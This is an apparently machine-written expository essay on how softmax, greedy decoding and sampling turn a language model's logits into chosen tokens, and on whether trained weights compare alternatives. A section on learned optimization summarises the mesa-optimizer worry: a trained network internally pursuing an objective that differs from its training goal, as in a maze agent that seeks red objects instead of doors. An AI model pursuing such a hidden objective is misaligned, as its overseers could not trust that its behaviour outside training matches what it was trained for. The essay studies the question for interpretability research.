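# Output softmax, sampling and expert routing: selection that a neural network did not learn

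## Scores, selection rules and what counts as a learned comparison

A language model is a neural network that computes a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. A separate procedure, written by programmers rather than learned in training, uses the scores to pick the next one. Image classifiers work in much the same way, with a network that scores each class and a fixed rule that reports the class with the highest score. The fixed rule produces a choice whether or not the network compared the alternatives, so the choice alone does not show that it did.

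*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on prompts that contain a fact ("Corn is yellow"), a question about the colour of corn, and four colours labelled A to D. When yellow is second in the list, the correct output is B, and many of the models answer correctly almost every time. However, the evaluation script compares only the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and reports the letter with the highest. This raises the question of whether the model or the script chose B.

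The script would have named some letter whatever the network had computed. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents an extreme case. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked for a forecast of how many readers out of a hundred would get it right. The only permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one such prompt, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, put practically all its probability on the letter A, because its reply was going to begin by answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together received about 5 × 10⁻¹² of the probability. The scoring method rescales these five probabilities to sum to one and returns a forecast anyway. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, forecasts obtained this way were no better than chance at ranking a reader's correctness.

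In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues compared the scores for "True" and "False" at a position where the two words together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability. The comparison still predicted fairly well whether the model's own answer was correct. A network can therefore supply informative scores for words it would almost never produce, while the script alone chooses between those words.

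Even when B is the most probable token, the reason may have little to do with the second option. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes part of the models' uneven use of the letters to a bias toward certain letters themselves. Shuffling the letters among the options changed the unevenness little, and removing them reduced it notably, though not for every model and task.

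### From text to a chosen token

Most current language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer produces text. The text is first split into tokens (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four). Each token becomes a long vector, which a stack of layers revises. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text but never from later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream.

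After the last layer the network multiplies the final vector by a trained matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score per token, its logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only A, B, C and D, with logits 2, 3, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.25, 0.67, 0.05 and 0.03. Adding 100 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because the factor exp(100) cancels. So only the differences between logits are meaningful, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. Softmax also preserves order, so the argmax, the operation that returns the item with the highest score, gives B for both the logits and the probabilities.

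The decoder rule, a procedure outside the network, then turns the scores into a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, picks the highest-scoring token (the argmax), appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Softmax makes the probability of B depend on every other logit, so raising the logit of A lowers the probability of B even if B's own logit stays the same. This is a comparison in an arithmetical sense, but softmax has no trained parameters and would apply the same calculation to the logits of a network with random weights. Logits are therefore a safer measure for experimenters who want to know what the weights do. Wiegreffe and colleagues give another reason to look at logits: when a component pushes a letter's logit below the average, the effect can disappear after softmax because the probability was already close to zero.

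### Ablation and activation patching

Much of the evidence about what happens inside a network comes from interfering with it while it runs. In ablation, the researcher replaces an activation (a vector or number the network computes on the way to its output) with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the activation with the value it took on a different input.

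Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to explain how zeroing an activation differs from patching it. The activations on this prompt carry the facts that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation destroys whatever it carried, while patching can be more selective. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation swapped in and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris". Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the measurement can reflect only how the model handles the landmark. Repeating the swap for each layer and position maps where that information is.

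To test whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, an experimenter copies it from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary. The two tests can disagree when a behaviour needs two components together, because restoring only one achieves nothing, while breaking either one destroys the behaviour. A weak result from ablation is also poor evidence that a component was idle, because other parts of the attention mechanism, called backup heads, can take over when an experimenter disables it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and cite a study in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect.

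Reading an activation can point to a different answer than intervening on it. Lincroft and colleagues' tool can apply the unembedding to a middle layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and list the tokens closest to that layer's state. At layer 20, on the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the list ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The readout alone would suggest a country, but copying the same state into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum changes the predicted word from "Rome" to "Paris".

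Wiegreffe and colleagues used patching to find where a model represents its answer letter on multiple-choice questions. They ran two versions of a question, the first with A as the right answer and the second with B, and copied the state at the last position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, copying before layer 24 left the output on the colour task unchanged, and copying at layer 24 changed it to B. This is good evidence that the network itself has selected a letter by about that depth, before any script runs, though it doesn't show how the network selected it.

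### Scoring, comparing and acting

A choice involves three steps: scoring the alternatives, comparing the scores, and acting on the result. Each can happen in trained weights, in the decoder outside the network, or in fixed architecture, meaning operations inside the network that designers set and training cannot change. The softmax within attention is fixed architecture, and so is a router's selection of which sub-networks run on a token. In greedy decoding, the weights produce the scores, the argmax compares them, and the decoder appends a token. Disputes are nearly always about the comparison, since nobody doubts that trained weights do the scoring.

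*Independent scoring* gives each alternative a score that does not depend on the other alternatives. A *learned comparison* is a computation, set by trained weights, in which the relative standing of two alternatives changes what the network computes next.

An older way of running multiple-choice tests is a clear example of independent scoring. As Wiegreffe and colleagues describe it, evaluators appended each answer to the question separately and had the model score each combination, so a question with four answers took four runs. The weights cannot have compared the answers, because no run contained more than one. The only comparison was the evaluator's argmax over the scores.

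Once all four options stand in the prompt, a learned comparison becomes possible, since later positions can draw on every option. It does not become necessary. In the corn task a network could check each colour against the sentence "Corn is yellow" and pass along the letter of the one that matches, without ever relating grey to blue. Even a question such as "which of these numbers is the largest?" need not force the issue. The network could set the logit of each letter according to the size of the number beside it and leave the rest to the argmax. (A request for the second-largest number is different: no independent score followed by an argmax can always meet it.)

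Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, come close to observing the separate jobs inside a network. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on activations from two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the middle layers, immediately after the last option, a probe could recover the position of the winning option. A probe could recover the output letter only later, near the point of answering. When the researchers reassigned the letters among the options, the early probes still tracked the winner's position, and the late probes tracked its new letter. They conclude that the models first select a winner and then attach a letter to it.

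Their own patching experiments weaken the first half of that conclusion. Transplanting the winner signal at the end of the options had a negligible effect on the answer, whereas transplanting it at the last token before the answer had a strong effect. The early signal is present, but there is no sign that it controls the output by itself. The probe results are also ambiguous, because a four-way probe computes four scores and reports the highest, which is itself an argmax. If the activation held only four independent scores, the probe would still find a "winner", but the comparison would have taken place in the probe rather than the network.

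More recent work also leaves the question open. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) found structure linking the options to one another in the late layers of 14 models, and showed that copying in one candidate's internal states made that candidate the top choice in about one example in ten. But the structure was measured with covariance, which is symmetric and, as Eliasof acknowledges, doesn't show causal direction. The copying may also have raised only that candidate's own score, which would make it win more often even if the model scored each candidate independently.

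### Why the location of the comparison matters

Much of the interest in these questions comes from a worry that training might produce optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that meets this definition because training happened to produce such a search.

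The danger is that training checks the network's behaviour on the training data but not its objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to search for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that had learned to search for red things would navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

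On this account, whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure", so its input-output behaviour does not settle the question. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything; its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues say image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, although training has optimized them. Yet a classifier typically ends by scoring a long list of alternatives and reporting the best one, which looks like deliberation. If this does not make a classifier an optimizer, it cannot make a language model one either, so the way a language model chooses its output is not evidence of a mesa-optimizer.

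Read literally, the definition of search seems to fit the whole system of a network and its argmax, which goes through every token and takes the highest-scoring one. This does not bear on mesa-optimization, because the part that goes through the list was not trained. The 2019 paper allows for such hybrids. It describes TreeQN, a game-playing agent whose designers built tree search into the network, as an optimizer "by design", and it discusses hard-coded optimization in which the learned part provides only the objective function. Greedy decoding resembles a very weak version of the latter, in which the search is a single pass over a list.

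### Doubts about the notion of search

Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing an objective coherently. NicholasKees and janus (2022) go further in *Searching for Search*, writing that when they look at an actual system and ask whether it is doing search, "we realize that we don't really understand the question."

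Some algorithms plainly count as search, such as the tree search in chess programs, but people disagree about natural selection and gradient descent. An image classifier narrows a huge range of inputs down to one class, layer by layer, but hardly anyone means this when they worry about internal optimization. People often solve problems without listing candidate solutions. A chess player may look for threats that any workable plan has to deal with, and a network that did something similar would contain no list of candidate moves for a researcher to find. In a transformer, the number of layers limits the number of consecutive steps, and a subroutine needed at several depths has to be learned separately at each. Probes offer limited help, since one that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network may be responding to the number of pieces left on the board.

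A definition of search can also be too broad to use for examining a network. If it includes random generation with pruning, gradient descent and binary search, it will also include nearly any process that ends with an answer, even a thermostat "searching" over up and down.

Given these objections, "is this network searching?" is probably the wrong question to start from. The objections don't apply to the narrower question of whether alternatives were compared and, if so, whether trained weights did the comparing. To answer it, a researcher must be able to identify two alternatives inside the network and change the standing of one while holding the other fixed, but doesn't need a theory of how candidates arise or a view about whether the network has a goal. Researchers have been able to attempt this in a few cases, including a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

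The narrower question shares part of the difficulty. If a network represents its alternatives in a form that nobody recognises, researchers could miss a comparison, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Comparison also differs from search. A network might compare two options once and stop, which few people would call search, while gradient descent searches by adjusting a single candidate without comparing it with another.

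## The output layer and greedy decoding

In greedy decoding, only two operations follow the last transformer layer. The trained output layer, or unembedding, produces the logits, and the argmax then selects the token with the largest one. Any comparison between tokens after the last transformer layer must occur in one of these operations, and both are simple enough to write out in full.

### From the final vector to a token

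Call the final vector h. For each token i, the output layer stores a weight vector w_i of the same length as h and, in some models, a single extra number b_i, the bias. The logit is

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

The dot product w_i · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives this formula, without the bias, as the standard output layer, and notes that h depends only on the text so far. The formula also applies beyond transformers. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Lost in Backpropagation* that architectures with very different hidden layers all end in one linear map followed by softmax.

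*CSV-Decode* (2025), a proposal for speeding up this step, illustrates its size with GPT-3, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and an h of 12,288 numbers. GPT-3's output layer contains over 600 million weights, and every time the network produces a token, it computes one dot product for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is independent of the others, so a computer could calculate them in any order, or on separate machines, and get the same logits. Deleting the weight vector for "Paris", for example, would not change the logit of "Rome".

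The logits tend to move together because they all depend on the same h. If "Paris" and "Lyon" have similar weight vectors, a change in h that raises one logit will usually raise the other, but neither logit is computed from the other.

Softmax preserves the order of the logits because the exponential function is increasing and every token has the same denominator. Greedy decoding needs only the order, so it can skip softmax altogether, as *Sigsoftmax* (2018) notes. *Reduced Softmax Unit for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2022) turns this into a hardware design. On a chip that only has to report the predicted class, a comparator, which finds the largest of its inputs, can replace the softmax unit without changing any prediction. (A decoder that samples can't take this shortcut, because it needs the probabilities themselves.)

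There is also a geometric way to describe the argmax. Token i beats token j when

(w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j) > 0

which means that h lies on token i's side of a flat boundary. Token i wins outright when h lies on its side of the boundary with every other token. The output layer therefore divides the space of possible final vectors into regions, one for each token that can win. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, drew a slice through this space for Qwen-2 0.5B, a small open model. The final vector for "The quick brown fox" fell in the region for "jumps", and the one for "https://" fell in the region for "www".

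Training determines where these boundaries lie, but the output layer is still not a learned comparison, because the network never computes the difference w_i − w_j. That difference appears only when someone analyses the result. A learned comparison also has to change what the network computes next, and the network computes nothing after the output layer. Its next run receives the winning token but not the logits.

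### The largest and the second-largest of three numbers

Suppose a network receives three numbers, x_1, x_2 and x_3, and has to report the position of the largest. It can do this by copying its inputs to its logits:

z_i = x_i

In the output layer, h is the list of three numbers, the biases are zero, and the weight vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Given (4, 9, 2), the logits are 4, 9 and 2, and the argmax returns position 2. All of the comparing happens in the argmax. The network finds the position of the largest number on every input without a tie, and it would work just as well for a thousand numbers.

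This network only copies three numbers, but the softmax probabilities can make it look as if it is weighing a decision. On (4, 9, 2), softmax gives position 2 about 99% of the probability, which someone who saw only the probabilities might describe as an easy decision. On (8.9, 9, 2), it gives position 2 about 52% and position 1 about 47%, which the same person might describe as a close call.

Asking for the second-largest number changes the situation. Suppose the network still scores each item independently, so that z_i = f_i(x_i), where each f_i can be as complicated as one likes and can differ from position to position. Consider two inputs:

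- For (9, 5, 3), the second-largest number is 5, so position 2 must win. This requires z_2 > z_3, that is, f_2(5) > f_3(3).
- For (1, 5, 3), the second-largest number is 3, so position 3 must win. This requires z_3 > z_2, that is, f_3(3) > f_2(5).

Items 2 and 3 are the same in both inputs, so f_2(5) and f_3(3) are too, and the requirements contradict each other. Setting the scores equal does not help, because a fixed rule for breaking ties would favour the same position both times. Any network that scores the items independently must get at least one of these inputs wrong.

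Independent scoring can still beat chance on average. If the three numbers are independent draws from one continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero, the score z_i = −|x_i| picks the number closest to zero, which is the second-largest half of the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. So accuracy above chance is not evidence that the items interact. Better evidence comes from pairs of inputs like the two above, where only one item changes and the order of the other two scores has to flip.

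The output layer cannot supply the interaction by itself, even if it makes each logit a weighted sum of all three numbers. The boundaries between its regions are flat, so a position that wins at two points also wins everywhere on the straight line between them. Position 2 is the right answer for (9, 5, 3) and for (3, 5, 8), so an output layer that gets both right must also choose position 2 at their midpoint, (6, 5, 5.5). That choice is wrong, because position 2 holds the smallest number there. The items therefore have to interact nonlinearly before the output layer.

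One common nonlinear operation is enough. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone, and it can compute the larger of two numbers:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

The ReLU is active only if a exceeds b, so what happens next depends on which number is larger. By combining a few such ReLUs, a network can find the maximum and minimum of the three numbers and subtract both from the total to get the second-largest value, m. It can then set the logits to z_i = −|x_i − m|. For (9, 5, 3) the logits are −4, 0 and −2, and for (1, 5, 3) they are −2, −2 and 0, so the argmax picks the second-largest number both times. The argmax still makes the final selection, but it needs the comparisons that produced m to select correctly.

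*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, includes some trained on this task. Their logits are a linear function of the hidden state, so with three or more numbers, an accurate network's hidden state must already encode how the numbers relate to one another.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The second-largest task closely resembles a problem in decision theory. The principle of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* holds that a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third option is available, or on what it is like. Amartya Sen offered a counterexample in which a person always takes the next-to-largest piece of cake. The person takes the small piece when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium piece when a large one is added. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, exactly characterised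 a rule of this kind, which picks the second-largest option if one option is uniquely largest and otherwise picks the options tied for largest.

Duncan Luce proposed a version for probabilistic choice in 1959. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Softmax satisfies this requirement for any given set of logits, because the denominators cancel:

p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j)

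Under softmax, the odds of position 2 over position 3 depend only on the logits z_2 and z_3. If an experimenter changes item 1 and these odds shift, at least one of the two logits must have changed. Item 1 must therefore have influenced another item's score inside the network, before the softmax.

A violation of the principle shows that the items interact, but they may also interact in a network whose choices never violate it. For example, a network could sort all three numbers internally and report the position of the largest.

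One reply to Sen is that his example leaves out part of what the person cares about. A piece of cake that is the largest on the table is a different option from the same piece when it is not the largest. Once the options are described this way, the person's choices are consistent. The same reply applies to a network. If each number came with its rank, independent scoring could find the second-largest by giving rank 2 a high score and every other rank a low one. But a number's rank depends on the other numbers, so an earlier step must compare them to supply the ranks. In a language model, the layers that produce h would do this.

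A learned comparison requires interaction between the items, but interaction alone isn't enough. Suppose a network subtracts the average of the three numbers from each of them, so that z_i = x_i − (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3. Every logit now depends on every item, but the differences between the numbers are unchanged, so the argmax still does all the comparing. The final normalisation layer of a transformer also couples the logits without ranking anything.

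A network may interpret the option "bank" as the side of a river when the list also contains "river" and "shore", and as a financial institution when the list contains "loan" and "savings". The score of "bank" could then depend heavily on the other options because they affect its meaning, even if the network hasn't determined which option is better.

### What the final vector may already contain

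The output layer does not need to compare anything, but every logit depends on h, and h may already hold the result of a comparison. For example, a network could use ReLUs to find the largest of three numbers, then set the logit of the winning position to 10 and the other two to 0. On every input without a tie, it would make the same choice as the network that copies its inputs to its logits, so nobody could tell the two apart from their choices on those inputs, however many were recorded.

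The output probabilities would distinguish these two networks, since the copying network gives the largest number only a slightly higher probability when the second largest is close to it. But they could not distinguish the copying network from one that computes the maximum, m, with ReLUs and then outputs z_i = x_i − m. On (4, 9, 2), this network's logits are −5, 0 and −7. These have the same differences as 4, 9 and 2, so softmax turns them into the same probabilities. The same is true for every input, even though only one of the networks compares the numbers internally.

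In the same example, the network that subtracts the maximum compares its inputs, but it would make the same choices without the subtraction. Finding a comparison inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the output depends on it.

The alternatives at a language model's output layer may differ from the alternatives in the question. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) points out that the layer's weight vectors are the same in every context. In the question about the colour of corn, the vector for the token B is the same whether B stands for yellow or for grey. The output layer measures how well h matches the vectors for A, B, C and D, and has no separate access to the colours. Whether the network compared the colours or checked each one separately, it did so in earlier layers. Either process could produce an h that points toward the vector for B, so the patching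 result for Olmo 7B Instruct is consistent with both.

### Cross-entropy training

One objection is that training is itself comparative. It adjusts a language model's weights to make the correct token more probable, and under softmax one token can gain probability only if others lose it. Perhaps a network trained on billions of such examples has learned to compare.

The training objective, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, y. Substituting the softmax formula gives

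L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

To see how the loss responds to a logit z_i, differentiate each term. The first term contributes −1 if i is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just p_i. Therefore

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − t_i

where t_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others (a "one-hot" target). Godey and Artzi use the same expression with all occurrences of a context taken together, so that the observed frequencies of the next tokens replace the ones and zeros.

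In the earlier example with four letters, the probabilities of A, B, C and D were 0.25, 0.67, 0.05 and 0.03. If the correct answer is A, the gradient is −0.75, 0.67, 0.05 and 0.03. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises A's logit and lowers the others, with the largest decrease for B because B is the most probable wrong answer. The change to each weight vector w_i is proportional to (t_i − p_i)h, and p_i depends on every logit. The objection is therefore partly right, because during training the change to one token's weights depends on how all the other tokens scored.

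But the probabilities affect only the training updates. After training, w_i and b_i are fixed, and the network computes each logit z_i = w_i · h + b_i without using any other logit.

A very small network makes this concrete. Give it a single trainable weight, a, set z_i = a·x_i, and train it with cross-entropy to find the largest of three numbers. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a is

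∂L/∂a = Σ_i (p_i − t_i)x_i

The gradient is the average of the three numbers, weighted by their probabilities, minus the largest number. An average cannot exceed the largest number, so whenever the numbers differ, the gradient is negative and training increases a. Suppose a starts at 0 and the first example is (4, 9, 2). The three probabilities are equal, the average is 5, and the gradient is 5 − 9 = −4. With a step size of 0.1, a becomes 0.4 and the logits become 1.6, 3.6 and 0.8. From then on the network is right on every input without a tie. Training was competitive throughout, but each logit depends on only one number. Further training could not change this, because the network has no connection through which one number could affect another's logit.

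A network with more connections could learn to compare. The networks in AlgZoo were also trained with softmax cross-entropy, and their task requires the numbers to interact. The same loss function can produce a network that relates its inputs or one that does not, so we cannot infer from the loss function which kind training has produced.

A weaker form of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that competition between tokens might encourage internal comparison wherever the architecture permits it. There is little reason to expect this when the task is to find the largest number. As *a* grows, the copying network's loss on any fixed set of examples without ties falls toward zero, so comparison could improve it very little. The objection is stronger for natural language, because nobody has shown that independent scores would be enough.

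There is some evidence that the earlier layers receive only imprecise information about how the tokens compare. The gradient over the logits has one entry per token, but passing back through the output layer reduces it to a vector of the same length as h. Godey and Artzi measured this effect in several families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and found that 95–99% of the size of the gradient disappears. In Llama-3.1-70B, the entry for the correct token kept its sign, the other large entries became much weaker, and the entries for the many improbable tokens turned largely into noise. This finding concerns the efficiency of training and doesn't rule out learned comparison, as the models evidently learned a great deal from what remained. But it makes it less plausible that every comparison among 100,000 tokens affects the rest of the network.

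### Tokens that can never win

The output layer's weights can also prevent greedy decoding from ever choosing a particular token, whatever the prompt. A token is *unargmaxable* if no final vector h gives it the highest logit. Demeter and colleagues described the problem in 2020. Without biases, it arises when a token's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, meaning that it is a weighted average of them.

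For example, suppose h has two entries and four tokens have these weight vectors:

w_1 = (2, 0), w_2 = (−1, 2), w_3 = (−1, −2), w_4 = (0.5, 0)

Here w_4 is half of w_1 plus a quarter each of w_2 and w_3. Because logits are dot products, z_4 = ½z_1 + ¼z_2 + ¼z_3 for every possible h. An average can't exceed its largest term, so token 4 never has the highest logit alone. Even an h that points exactly in the direction of w_4, such as (10, 0), gives token 4 a logit of 5 and token 1 a logit of 20. This follows from the positions of the four vectors, whatever the network computes from the text. The absence of token 4 from the model's output is therefore not evidence that the network computed a better choice each time.

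Whole rankings can be impossible in the same way. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) shows that with a two-entry h and no biases, only 12 of the 24 possible orders of four tokens can occur. Different weights allow different orders, but never more than 12. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* gives an example in which the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram, so that king − man equals queen − woman. Without biases, the logits of "king" and "woman" then always have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". The output layer therefore can't rank both "king" and "woman" above both "queen" and "man", even when a sentence could continue with either of the first two but not with the others.

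To find out how often unargmaxable tokens occur in practice, Grivas and colleagues tested 143 translation models and 7 language models, all public. For each token, they first ran a quick search for an h that gives that token the highest score. The search starts with h equal to the token's own weight vector and, if another token scores higher, reflects h across the boundary between the two and tries again. If this failed after 2,500 steps, they used linear programming, which either finds such an h or proves that none exists.

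Thirteen models had tokens that could never have the highest probability. All thirteen were translation models from Helsinki-NLP's OPUS collection. The seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had no such tokens. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and fragments of garbled text. Only two were word stems, and in both cases the model could produce the word from other tokens. Grivas and colleagues concluded that the effect on translation quality was probably small. They did not test beam search, which translation systems usually use instead of greedy decoding.

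Unargmaxable tokens become less likely as h gets more entries. With random weights and 10,000 tokens, the same researchers expected none once h had more than about 30 entries. But trained weights are not random, and the thirteen affected models had an h of 512 entries.

Later work mostly suggests that the limitation is milder for single tokens. Godey and Artzi prove that, with suitable weights, an h with only two entries can rank the right token first in every context, though they don't show that training finds such weights. Basri and Jacobs (2026) show in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even an output layer with random weights can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens at once. According to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), a customer who has only a model's outputs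 can recover enough of the outputs' geometry to identify unargmaxable tokens.

The limitation is more serious when the output is a combination of labels. Some classifiers can attach several labels to one input, making a separate yes-or-no decision for each. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) shows that if there are fewer features than labels, a very large number of combinations can never occur. The paper also describes an output layer that guarantees that every combination of up to a chosen number of labels can occur.

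Meyer and colleagues found a limit on the long texts that any transformer can produce under greedy decoding. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a transformer can distinguish only finitely many prompts of a given length, and greedy decoding turns each prompt into exactly one continuation. The number of possible continuations multiplies by the size of the vocabulary with every extra token, so it soon far exceeds the number of prompts. Beyond a certain length, which grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, there are almost no continuations that a prompt of that length can produce. In their experiments, the predicted limit was within a factor of ten of what real models achieved.

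## Sampling and search carried out by the decoder

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, but chat systems usually sample tokens at random, and some decoders generate several texts and keep one. The same network can appear decisive, hesitant or able to plan ahead, depending on the decoder's rule.

### One set of logits under several rules

Suppose a network gives three tokens, A, B and C, the logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0. Greedy decoding picks A every time. A decoder that samples draws each token with its softmax probability, so it picks A about 49% of the time, B 44% and C 7%. Most sampling decoders also let the user set a temperature, T, which divides the logits before softmax:

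p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 0.1, the logits become 20, 19 and 0. The decoder then picks A about 73% of the time, B 27%, and C less than once in a hundred million draws. At T = 2, the figures are 43%, 41% and 16%. All the probability moves to the top option as T approaches zero, and the options become equally likely as T grows without limit (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*).

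The network computes the same three logits each time, but someone who saw only the chosen tokens might call it certain under greedy decoding, undecided at temperature 1 and fairly confident at temperature 0.1. A different network with logits 20, 19 and 0, sampled at temperature 1, would pick A, B and C exactly as often as this one does at temperature 0.1. The frequencies alone therefore can't show whether a strong preference for one token comes from the weights or the temperature.

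Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the risk of sampling an unsuitable token grows with the length of the text. If the unsuitable tokens together have a 1% chance at each step, a decoder has only about a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without drawing one. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes two common remedies. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, p, so the number of tokens varies from step to step.

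*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling and reports that the nucleus, the set of tokens sampled from at each step, usually contains between one and a thousand tokens. It also reports that the model assigned much lower probability to text from pure sampling than to human writing, and higher probability to text from top-k sampling and from methods that maximise probability.

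In the example above, top-k sampling with k = 2 removes C and picks A about 52% of the time and B 48%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 does the same. With p = 0.4, it keeps only A, so here it is identical to greedy decoding.

These cut-offs can also make the options appear to interact. If k stays at 2 and C's logit rises from 0 to 3, only C and A survive the cut-off, so the decoder never picks B, although the logits of A and B have not changed. A third option has altered the odds between A and B, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. An experimenter might conclude that C lowered the network's score for B, when the cut-off removed B. To use such a violation as evidence about the network, the experimenter has to switch off the cut-offs or read the logits directly.

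### Sampling as noise plus an argmax

A decoder can sample a token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the argmax of the result, a method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token i, the decoder draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes g_i = −log(−log U), which follows a standard Gumbel distribution. It then adds g_i to the logit z_i and picks the token with the largest total.

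For example, if the three values of U are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the noise is about −0.19, 0.67 and 0.37. The noisy scores of A, B and C are then 1.81, 2.57 and 0.37, so the decoder selects B. Over many draws, it selects each token at a rate equal to the token's softmax probability.

The proof takes only a few lines, and *Spatially Structured Regression for Non-conformable Spaces* (2024), a statistics paper on cancer imaging, sets it out step by step. A standard Gumbel variable is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose token j's noisy score is x. Token i's score is below x with probability exp(−exp(z_i − x)), and because the noise is independent, the probability that every other token is below x is the product

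Π_{i≠j} exp(−exp(z_i − x)) = exp(−exp(−x) · Σ_{i≠j} exp(z_i))

The probability density of token j's own score at x is exp(z_j − x) · exp(−exp(z_j − x)). Multiplying this by the product above adds the missing term to the sum. With S = Σ_i exp(z_i), now over all tokens, the result is

exp(z_j) · exp(−x) · exp(−S · exp(−x))

To get the total probability that j wins, integrate over every possible x. Substituting u = exp(−x) gives

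P(j wins) = exp(z_j) · ∫₀^∞ exp(−S·u) du = exp(z_j) / S

which is the softmax probability.

Huijben and colleagues give a more intuitive explanation of softmax sampling, using arrivals at a scientific poster. Students arrive at an average rate of eight an hour and professors at two an hour, independently of each other. The chance that the first person to arrive is a student is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. In softmax sampling, token i arrives at the rate exp(z_i), which does not depend on the other tokens' rates, and the decoder takes whichever token arrives first.

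The trick also makes temperature easy to interpret. Huijben and colleagues show that multiplying the noise by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by it, so greedy decoding is sampling with the noise turned off. A leads B by only 0.1, while standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28. Because the noise is so much larger than the gap, B wins almost as often as A at temperature 1, which can look like hesitation.

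*The Concrete Distribution* (2016) describes the Gumbel-max trick as a way to split sampling into noise from a fixed distribution and a deterministic function, which adds the noise to the logits and takes the argmax. Only the logits come from trained weights. The decoder can find the token with the largest sum in a single pass over the logits, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out, so it doesn't need to calculate the probabilities.

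### Luce's rule and Thurstone's model

Psychologists had reached the same result by studying people. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that each option produces a random impression in a person's mind, equal to a fixed value plus noise, and that the person picks the option with the largest impression. Luce's axiom, which requires stable odds, only restricts the probabilities of the choices and doesn't describe a mental process.

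Holman and Marley showed that Thurstone's model satisfies Luce's axiom if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) later proved that no other distribution of independent noise does this if people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. With pairs alone, other distributions also work.

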